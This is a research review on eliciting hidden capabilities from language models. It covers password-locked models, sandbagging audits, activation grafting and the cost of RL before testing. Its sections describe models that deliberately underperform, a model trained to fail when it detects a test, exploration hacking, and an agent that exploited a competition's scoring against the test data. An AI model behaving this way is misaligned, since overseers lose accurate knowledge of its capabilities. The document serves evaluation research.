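Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model could have done before the training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model's bad answers when it didn't. The model's answers with the password show what it can do, so the researchers could check how much of that performance other methods recovered without it.

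By one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. The same problem arises with training data. Training on one good transcript is more like asking the model to imitate a translator, but training on ten thousand may supply the ability, as the dictionary does.

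The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. When the answer was a long text, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

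One worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weaker model's bad answers. This slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, although those answers could hardly have taught the models to do better. Any further training may therefore disturb a lock a little.

Demonstrations of middling quality worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older open model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. This matters for AI research because a model might one day be better at it than the people who write its demonstrations.

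Fine-tuning a locked model on one subject also unlocked its ability in others. Without the password, one locked model solved about 3% of the maths problems. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra, raised its average across all areas to about 45%, roughly as high as demonstrations from every area did. When a model was locked on both maths and code, demonstrations of only one raised the average over the two from about 5% to nearly 30%. Fine-tuning on one area still helped somewhat in others when each area had its own password, but those locks hid the ability less completely. In one case, the model already solved about 31% of the problems without a password.

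However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a kind of problem they had never locked did little to unlock the others. An evaluator's practice tasks may therefore need to include some on which the model sandbags. This is a weak point in the argument that training removes sandbagging, because the argument assumes that the model underperforms on the practice tasks as well as on the test.

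RL is an alternative when there are no good demonstrations but someone can judge the answers. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining bugs if the locked model's answers weren't too bad to begin with. It worked less well on maths when the model had learned to imitate a very weak one, because there were few correct solutions to reward. A model that had learned to produce random text didn't recover at all.

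Fine-tuning may remove the lock easily only because the lock was itself added by fine-tuning, which might make only shallow changes. To test this, the researchers trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked them, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations as for similar models that had acquired the lock later. The tiny models only had to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, so this is weak evidence about a frontier model that learned to hide an ability during its original training.

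### When prompting fails, and when fine-tuning does

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. Some of the models it tested had a stronger lock that combined a password with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have greatly underestimated how well those models could program.

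In a newer comparison, however, prompting often beat fine-tuning. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested four Mistral models with the locks from *The Elicitation Game*. In the table, "prefill" means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to a correct answer, and LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

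| Method | Password, base model | Password, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

The choice of demonstrations may explain part of this. Niyigaba and colleagues took them from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, whereas Le and colleagues describe the original locked models as hiding answers about hazardous science. If so, the models were fine-tuned on subjects that weren't locked, an approach that hadn't worked well for Greenblatt and colleagues either.

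Results also varied a lot between runs. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it on four correct answers. Over five runs, its mean score on a science exam was 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. An evaluator who saw only a low-scoring run might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability. More demonstrations reduced the variation, but repeating the training with different examples is still a sensible precaution.

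### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried to recreate the position of an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. The two that were sandbagging were versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, that had learned to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt contained a trigger. One, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything, and the other, Oak, only on hacking exercises.

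At first the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It judged one model in five correctly, and was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The red team's preparation had made Cedar's mistakes look like those of an ordinary weaker model. Once training was allowed, the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one successful transcript from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the blue team changed its mind.

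It ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, while Oak's trigger raised it by only 13. About 22 points of the gain therefore came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak a useful technique, or brought out an ability that Oak didn't show even when unlocked.

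Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a difficult science exam after training on a single example, and the blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on examples of the test tasks as a precaution. This is good advice for someone who wants to know how high a model can score, but a higher score after training doesn't show whether the original model was holding back, or by how much.

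Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so it may be little more than a reflex. A real sandbagger might notice the attempt to unlock it and adapt. But it might also have to think about when and how to sandbag, which an evaluator could catch in its written reasoning.

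Training on demonstrations is particularly difficult for research, because nobody may be able to write a perfect demonstration of an open-ended project. Training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could also disrupt the way it has learned to think and make it worse. RL avoids both problems if evaluators can judge the results. However, researchers can make models that resist RL elicitation, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies in settings that include AI R&D coding benchmarks.

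### Recovering an ability without any training

If researchers can recover an ability without changing the weights, it is much harder to argue that they taught it. Le and colleagues did this by changing a model's activations while it answered questions. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some layer, and let $v$ be the direction, of length 1, in which that state differs on average between honest answers and sandbagging ones. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces $h$ with

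$$h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v.$$

This replaces the state's value along that direction with $t^\star$, the value it has when the model is honest. The rest of $h$ stays the same.

In one small Qwen model, the value was about −28 with the lock on and 68 with it off. Setting it to 0 recovered only 26% of the lost performance. Accuracy stayed low until the value was around 60% of the way from −28 to 68, then rose steeply, so the lock seems to work like a switch. Earlier attempts to steer locked models by adding a fixed vector may have failed because the vector was too small to flip it.

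Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. The edit inserts the same value for every question, so it can't be supplying the answers. This suggests that fine-tuning these models also mostly removes the lock.

Grafting also worked on a model that had learned through RL to fail whenever it detected signs of a test. That model answered 85% of questions correctly when it detected no such signs and 4% when it did, and grafting recovered almost all of the difference. Grafting was less reliable on code, where it worked on models that specialise in programming but did poorly on a general reasoning model and made that model's writing less fluent. It failed against circuit-breaking because the model disrupts its activations again at later layers.

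To use grafting, an evaluator needs to know what honest activations look like. Le and colleagues got them from the locked models by supplying the password, which nobody would have for a real sandbagger. An evaluator can instead use a prompt that makes the model answer honestly, or a few honest examples. But the direction used for grafting depends on how the sandbagging arose, so a direction learned from a model told to underperform won't unlock a model trained to underperform. A higher score after grafting is good evidence of a hidden ability. If the score doesn't rise, the ability may be absent or the evaluator may have used the wrong direction.

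### Training on the scored task

In a locked model, one demonstration brings out an ability that the researchers know is there. At the other extreme, an evaluator can train the model at length on the same task that will be scored. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small open model, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. They used RL, with the model's score on the competition's test data as the reward. Once the reward stopped improving, they ran 128 attempts and recorded the best.

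The researchers compared the small trained model with much larger models that had a scaffold but no further training, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On average, the small model's results were 22% better than Claude's. In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, its error was 0.124, against 0.436 for Claude and 0.884 for the untrained Qwen model in the same scaffold as Claude. The researchers count it as the best on 8 of the 12 competitions, but by their published scores it is first on only 7.

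How impressive this is depends partly on the 128 attempts. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 128 attempts with probability $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 128 |
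|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | Almost 100% |

The best of 128 is a fair measure of what a company could achieve if it can make that many attempts and recognise the best one. Automatic scoring makes this possible in a Kaggle competition. It would be much harder for a month-long project whose results take another month to check, so the 2% matters more there than the 92%. Choosing the best attempt by its final evaluation score also rewards luck.

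The prompted models could make more than one attempt, and their scaffold kept the best solution it found. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 didn't help much, so the small model's advantage probably didn't come only from having more attempts; training also improved what it wrote.

The model may have improved by learning which familiar methods work on a particular dataset, rather than how to do machine learning. The researchers had picked these 12 competitions because the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, and without valid solutions RL would have had little to reinforce. During training, the model moved from simple methods to slower and better ones, such as gradient boosting, a standard technique that was almost certainly in its earlier training data. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, it began by using the difference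 in length and later added word counts.

Training on the scored task can also teach a model to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. In an early version of the experiment, the agent had to find the phrase in each tweet that expressed the tweet's sentiment. It wrote code that computed the competition's scoring measure and searched the test tweets for the phrases that scored highest, instead of training a model to find them.

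Finding out whether the small model had become a better researcher in general would require testing it on competitions it hadn't trained on. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang leave that test, and training a large model on many tasks at once, for later work.

Training can be useful even if it doesn't make a model better in general. Test-time training, for example, updates a model on the problem it is currently trying to solve. A company that wanted a faster program for training its next model could let an agent practise on that one problem for days and keep the best program, even if the agent were no better at the next problem. An evaluator who wants to know how much AI could speed up research should therefore count such results, but credit them to the model, the training method and a lot of computing together. They don't show what the model could do in a single attempt at an unfamiliar problem.

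### What the untrained model can do in many attempts

The same arithmetic suggests a way to tell revealing from teaching, which is to give the untrained model many attempts and see whether it ever succeeds. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base their definition on whether the model could have produced a good answer before training within a practical budget of attempts and computing. They include a budget because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so any good answer was already possible before training. Training that makes answers already within the budget more common is elicitation, and training that brings new answers within the budget creates a capability.

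RL usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that gives $y$ with probability

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the original model was right once in 500 attempts, the trained one is right about 98% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the trained one is still right only about once in 45,000, and in practice RL would never have come across the right answer to reward it.

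Even a huge rise in the score on one attempt can therefore come from elicitation alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this is what usually happens. It compares models before and after RL over many attempts, and concludes that they could already produce all the same lines of reasoning before RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved 23.5% of them when sampled once per problem, and all 29 when sampled 64 times per problem. Much longer training did seem to improve reasoning itself, but only modestly.

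There is also good evidence that training can teach a new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fully solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, it solved them all. The family had 100 test puzzles, and if the model failed 128 times on each, its true success rate was almost certainly below about 0.02%. Failing 128 times on a single puzzle would be much weaker evidence, since a model with a 2.3% success rate would do that about 5% of the time.

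*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RL could do this. The model may already be able to do each small step, and RL makes the steps reliable enough to combine. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will get all twenty right about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on the separate steps raises its success rate on each to 95%, the model will complete the whole task about 36% of the time. The model could already do each step but almost never completed the task, so by Li and Liu's definition this is a new capability. Research projects have many steps, so training could plausibly produce large gains on them this way.

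*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that about two thirds of the maths and code studies it cites mainly stress better performance on the first attempt, while about a third report that RL also increased what models could solve given many attempts. This split doesn't settle the question, because the studies used different models, tasks and amounts of training. A later review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the dispute as unresolved. It also reports evidence that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve. Most of Du and colleagues' gain came from imitation, so the training probably taught the model some new abilities.

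Most of these experiments used maths or puzzles, where it is easy to run many attempts. The test is useless on a four-option exam, because a model guessing at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. Guessing is less of a problem when the model has to write a working program, but few evaluators have the resources to run hundreds of attempts at a task that takes a day.

Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5 hundreds of attempts at their machine learning tasks. If training made GPT-5 reliable on the tasks it had solved only some of the time, the training would mostly be eliciting an ability it already had. If GPT-5 began to solve tasks it had never solved, that would look more like teaching. Cai and colleagues didn't train GPT-5, so their results don't show which would happen.

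### Other ways to tell the difference

An evaluator can also look at how few examples it takes to produce a large gain. If one demonstration is enough, as it was with the locked models, the ability was probably there already. But a model can also learn the answer itself from one demonstration. In the auditing game, training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe brought most of the models, including honest ones, close to a perfect score. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves. A research transcript could have a similar effect if it contains a trick that works on many Kaggle competitions.

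Needing many examples doesn't prove that training taught the ability, either. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, it took hundreds of examples to unlock the models' ability to answer exam questions, and nobody had taught the models those subjects again.

Improvement on tasks that have little in common with the training is also good evidence that the training revealed an ability. Cedar's score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 points after the blue team trained it on one science question. The answer to a science question doesn't explain how to break into a computer, so teaching is an unlikely explanation. Oak showed almost no improvement of this kind. Training it on a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but didn't improve its score on the hacking exercises, where it was holding back. Narrow improvement like this is harder to interpret, because it could mean that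 the model learned a skill or that it was hiding only one.

Training can also reveal ability in a model that wasn't sandbagging. The honest Llama model that the blue team used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions after training on a coding transcript, the same gain as from training on one of those questions. It may just have learned to set out its answers better. The RL-trained models in the previous section that improved on a separate data science benchmark could have benefited in a similar way, since working code and valid submissions help on almost any such test.

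A developer that keeps its old models can give one of them the same training as a new model. Suppose that before the training, the new model scores 50 on a set of research tasks and the old one scores 30. If both reach about 65 after practising on the same 500 tasks, the practice probably supplied much of what the old model lacked. The new model's lead may then have come largely from having seen more tasks of this kind, and the scores from before the practice would exaggerate how much better it is at research. If instead the new model reaches 75 and the old one only 35, the new model already had some ability that the old one lacked.

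If the new model gains more from training than the other model, it may have had a hidden ability, or it may just learn faster. Equal gains are ambiguous too, because both models might have had the same hidden ability or the same bad habit. And if the test is nearly too easy for the new model, it has less room to improve. The comparison is better at showing whether one model is really ahead of another than at showing what either could do before training. This would be useful to Anthropic, which judged Claude Sonnet 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.

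*Frontis-MA1* comes fairly close to such an experiment, because its training method helped an older model almost as much as a newer one. Most of the improvement therefore probably didn't depend on an ability that only the newer model had. A developer could repeat the comparison with two generations of its own frontier models.

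## What training before testing costs

RL on maths problems is fairly cheap because a computer can check an answer almost instantly. Software bugs take longer to fix, but the tests that check a fix often run in seconds. Machine learning tasks cost much more to practise on because the agent may have to train a model of its own to find out whether an idea works, and it will usually try several ideas. The evaluator pays for all those experiments, including those in failed attempts.

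### Running the agent's code

According to Zhou and colleagues, the time it takes to run the agent's code for one training example grows in proportion to

$$N \cdot T_{\max} \cdot c_{\text{exec}},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, $T_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps in an attempt, and $c_{\text{exec}}$ is the time it takes to run the code at each step. An example is one use of a task, so a task that the model practises on twice counts as two.

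Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at each training example, with 20 steps per attempt. These numbers are illustrative, but Zhou and colleagues used 4 attempts of at most 20 steps. They found that code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 196 seconds to run on real MLE-bench competitions and 14 seconds on their synthetic tasks. If the attempts run one after another, one example takes about 8.9 hours at 200 seconds per step (8 × 20 × 200 = 32,000 seconds) and 40 minutes at 15 seconds per step. A thousand examples would take about 8,900 machine-hours with the real competitions and 670 with the synthetic tasks.

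For tasks as long as those in RE-Bench, the length of a whole run replaces $T_{\max} \cdot c_{\text{exec}}$. Those runs last 8 to 32 hours on eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Eight 8-hour attempts at a single example use 64 machine-hours, or 512 GPU-hours.

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median list price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026 for the H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that price, a thousand examples with 8 attempts each would cost:

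| Kind of task | One attempt | Machine-hours | GPU rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 15 seconds a step | 5 minutes | 670 | $2,600 |
| Kaggle-style, 200 seconds a step | 67 minutes | 8,900 | $35,000 |
| Day-long, on one GPU | 24 hours | 192,000 | $750,000 |
| RE-Bench, shortest | 8 hours on 8 GPUs | 64,000 | $2.0 million |
| RE-Bench, longest | 32 hours on 8 GPUs | 256,000 | $8.0 million |

A large customer would probably pay less, because the median for reserved H100s is $3.26 and Sarı's figures leave out privately negotiated contracts. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported this autumn that H100s cost 35% more to rent than in January, and the newer H200s 160% more. A developer that owns its GPUs pays no rent, but it can't use them for other work during the training.

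The table also leaves out the cost of running and updating the model. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values a frontier model's output at the $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) that customers paid for Grok 4. If each attempt produced 200,000 tokens, the 8,000 attempts behind each row of the table would add $24,000. That is far more than the rent for the synthetic tasks, a little less than the rent for the Kaggle-style ones, and very little compared with the rent for RE-Bench.

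### What tiny datasets leave out

Zhou and colleagues started from competitions with about 4 million data points on average and made synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 each. They couldn't take a small sample of each real dataset, because scores on a different test set can't be compared with the old leaderboard.

In the synthetic task on road damage, the agent gets 147 artificial images, labeled by an AI-written rule based on features like the number of edges in each image. This is a machine learning problem but not much of a research project, because each idea takes only fifteen seconds to try. The agent doesn't have to choose which of two experiments to run overnight on the GPUs, or predict the result of a large run from a small one.

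The time limits make this worse. Zhou and colleagues stopped any step that ran for more than 90 seconds during training, but allowed steps of up to 4 hours in the final test. They also excluded attempts that exceeded the limit from the training updates, so the model got no practice at judging when a slow experiment is worth the wait.

The medal gains on real competitions suggest that some of what the models learned carries over, perhaps mostly how to write working code. An evaluator can't conclude much about week-long projects from a low score after this kind of training.

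### Tasks, hosted training and staff

Someone has to build the training tasks first. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 do it. Of its 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and another 359 never became working tasks, which left 555. GPT-5 solved 185 of those some of the time, which made them well suited to RL, so it took more than five topics to produce each such task.

Collecting transcripts was also wasteful. Cai and colleagues aimed for 256 attempts at each task, each running on its own GPU. They got about 34,000 transcripts, or 61 per task, and threw away half of them. If each attempt took half an hour, like a run of MLGym, the 34,000 would have used 17,000 GPU-hours, costing about $67,000 at the H100 price.

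An evaluator could buy tasks instead. Barber and Denain asked 18 people in and around the industry about the market for RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, so 500 would usually cost $100,000 to $1 million, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Good research tasks are probably nearer the expensive end, because the seller needs experts in the field and has to check repeatedly that a model can't cheat the scoring.

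Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Evaluators have more reason than most customers to pay for them, because a developer may already have bought a non-exclusive task and trained its model on it.

Estimates of the cost of compute for training on each task vary widely. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400. Mechanize sells RL tasks and argues that buying cheap ones wastes compute, so it benefits if people believe the compute is expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low.

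The disagreement matters less for long research tasks, because running the code is expensive on its own. At $3.92 per GPU-hour, one 8-hour attempt on eight GPUs costs about $250, so even 100 attempts at a single task would cost about $25,000.

By comparison, the step that changes the weights can be very cheap. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, trains open models for customers. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B from July. Cai and colleagues trained their 8B model for at most 1,500 steps, with 64 transcripts per step and at most 32,768 tokens per transcript. The same training on Tinker would use at most 3.1 billion tokens and cost less than $1,400.

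Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly for small models, though he writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs. Tinker is more attractive for models too big for an evaluator to handle alone. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. Even with Tinker, an evaluator using RL would need other machines to run the agent's experiments.

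Closed models offer fewer options. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists RL on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, at $100 an hour. However, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users.

Staff could easily cost more than the computers if the tasks are short. If a research engineer costs $400,000 a year with overheads, an assumed figure, three engineers working for two months would cost $200,000, several times the GPU rent for a thousand Kaggle-style examples. Money may not be the main constraint, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts weren't especially hard to find, and that the bottleneck was managing them and checking their work.

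### The same test without training

An evaluator who skips the training still has to pay for the test. Zhou and colleagues allowed each agent in two of their scaffolds up to 24 hours on one H200 per competition. Testing one agent on all 22 competitions would therefore take at most 528 GPU-hours, or about $2,400 at Sarı's median H200 price of $4.61 per hour.

Their training consisted of 100 updates, each on 16 tasks with 4 attempts per task, for a total of 6,400 attempts. With the tiny datasets, at 20 steps per attempt and 14.31 seconds per step, running the agents' code would have taken at most 509 hours, slightly less than in the test. With the original datasets, it would have taken up to about 7,000 hours, or 13 times as long as in the test.

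The gap is much wider for tasks as long as RE-Bench's. Testing a model three times on each of ten 8-hour tasks would use 1,920 GPU-hours and cost about $7,500. Training it on tasks of that length with Zhou's schedule would use 410,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.6 million, more than 200 times as much. The evaluator would then have to run the test again on the trained model, which would add only about $7,500.

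A million or two is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, but it could be most of an outside evaluator's annual budget.

### Using up the tasks

Tasks used for training can't be reused for a clean test. An evaluator with 40 good research tasks might use 30 for training and keep 10 for the test. If the model succeeds on about half, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points with 40 tasks and 16 with 10. With only 10 test tasks, the evaluator could easily miss a 15-point gain from training.

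The 30 tasks can still be used to test the original model and the next one if the evaluator trains a separate copy and nobody puts the tasks or transcripts into later training data. Keeping them out is easier to guarantee when the evaluator does the training. If the developer does it, the evaluator has to hand over the tasks and trust the company to keep them away from its other teams.

Evaluators can train a model on synthetic tasks and save the real ones for testing, but synthetic tasks can overlap with the test too. Cai and colleagues compared their 555 tasks with the descriptions of two of their benchmarks and found no shared sequence of eight words. They also scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Only six tasks scored above 0.6, and those supplied less than 0.9% of the training transcripts. A check like this would catch copied tasks but miss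 tasks that have different descriptions and can be solved with the same trick.

### Time before a release

More machines can run more attempts at once, but each update still has to wait for the attempts before it, because in the kind of RL that Zhou and colleagues used, every attempt comes from the current version of the model. With their 100 updates and 8-hour tasks, training would take at least 800 hours, or 33 days, even with 64 eight-GPU machines running in parallel. At 32 hours per task, it would take more than four months.

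That is a long time just before a release. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI considered only changes that fitted into 14 business days. An evaluator might also have to train more than once, because a badly chosen reward can make the first run useless. This happened when Zhou and colleagues rewarded only gold medals.

Short tasks don't have this problem. If all the attempts in an update ran at once, the code in Zhou's 100 updates would take about 8 hours to run with the synthetic tasks and four and a half days with the original datasets. Developers can also let the attempts and updates overlap, so that the model learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. Zhou and colleagues avoided this because the model then trains on attempts that may no longer reflect its behaviour.

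An evaluator can build tasks and scoring scripts months ahead, but can't finish choosing which tasks to train on until the model exists. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, a task is useful for RL if the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, and some trainers drop it once the rate reaches about 70%. A new model may already succeed that often on many of the tasks that suited the last one. Training an earlier snapshot would give the evaluator more time, but the snapshot would lack whatever the model learned in its final weeks of training.

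### Containing the agent

RL gives a model thousands of chances to find out what raises its score, which may include breaking into the scorer or looking up the answers. With a strong model that has tools, this is a security problem as well as a measurement problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August and September 2026, and Free Press Journal covered the pause in OpenAI's frontier RL. An evaluator training a model on either company's machines might have had to stop too.

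Cai and colleagues kept their agents in sandboxes without access to the open internet. That is a sensible minimum, but researchers routinely download code libraries, datasets and other people's models. Blocking all of these downloads makes the agent's practice slightly artificial, while allowing them means somebody has to monitor how the agent uses the connection. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more compute, which would add $320,000 to a $1.6 million run.

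The evaluator also has to secure the trained copy. If the training works, the copy is a better AI research agent than the one the developer was planning to release, so its weights need at least as much protection. SFT on existing transcripts makes the model easier to contain during training, because it isn't taking any actions, but the copy still needs a secure sandbox for the test.

### Cheaper designs

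A developer could train one model in each generation, measure the gain, and add it to the scores of later models built on the same base. With six releases in a generation, this would cut the cost per release to a sixth. The older and newer models in *Frontis-MA1* gained similar amounts, which mildly supports this approach. But a later release may gain more or less from the training than the first. If sandbagging began with the third release, an experiment on the first would not detect it.

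Training a smaller version of the frontier model saves less on research tasks than one might expect. A smaller model is cheaper to run and update, but its experiments take just as long, and no term in $N \cdot T_{\max} \cdot c_{\text{exec}}$ depends on the size of the agent. A weaker model also succeeds less often, so it may need more attempts before RL has anything to reinforce. Using a smaller model saves more on Kaggle-style tasks with small datasets, where the model's own compute is a larger share of the total cost.

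Yang, Sarwar and colleagues predicted most of the scores instead of running the code to get them. Doing the same here, with real runs for only about 10% of the groups of attempts, would cut the 8,900 machine-hours to about 890. But their tasks were Kaggle competitions, and predicting the result of an unfamiliar 8-hour experiment from its code is probably much harder.

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations is the cheapest option. Training an 8B model on sixty transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would cost less than $3 per pass on Tinker. If experts had to produce the transcripts by doing 8-hour tasks, they would need 480 hours, and their time would be nearly the whole cost.

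Training on a few demonstrations often restored the hidden abilities of password-locked models, but Zhou's 8B and 14B models won extra medals only after RL. An evaluator could start with demonstrations and run RL only if a moderate gain could push the model's score past the threshold. Results from demonstrations alone don't justify stopping, because a model that shows no improvement after them might still improve a great deal with RL.

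## What external evaluators are allowed to train

An outside evaluator with enough money, tasks and time may still be unable to train a frontier model, because the developer holds the weights and decides who can change them. This was already a problem in March 2023, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported tests of whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, ran these tests without task-specific fine-tuning. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, later told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her team hadn't had the access needed for a proper evaluation. She said they could still reach some reasonable conclusions by making assumptions, because GPT-4 was so limited.

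Those assumptions held up fairly well. The team had predicted how quickly the public would find ways to get GPT-4 to do things that had seemed beyond it, and the public found fewer than expected. GPT-4 did keep improving, but Barnes attributed the largest gains to further training by OpenAI, the only party that could change the model's weights, rather than to clever prompting.

By 2024, people who compared developers' testing practices were asking for somewhat more. At a minimum, they wanted outside evaluators to have a helpful-only model almost as capable as the final one, without the filters that block requests in ordinary use. They counted good fine-tuning and RL access as a bonus. Letting outsiders train a model is a much bigger request than sharing a helpful-only one, which has little downside for the developer apart from possible embarrassment if the evaluator reports that the model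 misbehaved.

### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broad kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it.

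Dividing access into finer levels helps when testing AI R&D, because a helpful-only model and the public product both count as black-box access, and a developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights. For each level, the table shows what could still explain a low score on research tasks if the evaluator also has everything in the rows above.

| Access | What it adds | Remaining explanations for a low score, besides lack of ability |
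|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompts and a scaffold | Refusals, bad habits, sandbagging, limits on the number of queries |
| Helpful-only version | Answers without refusals | Bad habits, sandbagging |
| Visible reasoning | A record of why a run failed | Habits that prompts can't fix, sandbagging that the model doesn't write about |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training on example transcripts | Poor examples, skills that need practice |
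| RL on the evaluator's tasks | Practice with feedback | Bad rewards, too little training, exploration hacking |
| Weights | Any training method, and edits to activations | The evaluator's own lack of skill or computers |

Visible reasoning can help an evaluator work out why an agent stopped early, which might not be clear from the rest of the transcript. Suppose an agent submits its work after forty minutes of an eight-hour task. If it wrote that it was nearly out of time, the evaluator can correct that false belief and run the task again. If it wrote that it had no more ideas, a longer run probably won't help.

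Fine-tuning access would also allow a test that prompting can't replace. Barnes suggested collecting decisions that come up in long projects, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether to start again, together with the right answers. The evaluator would fine-tune the model to tell good decisions from bad ones. If the model still couldn't learn this from a reasonable amount of data, that would be fairly strong evidence that it couldn't manage a project that depends on such decisions.

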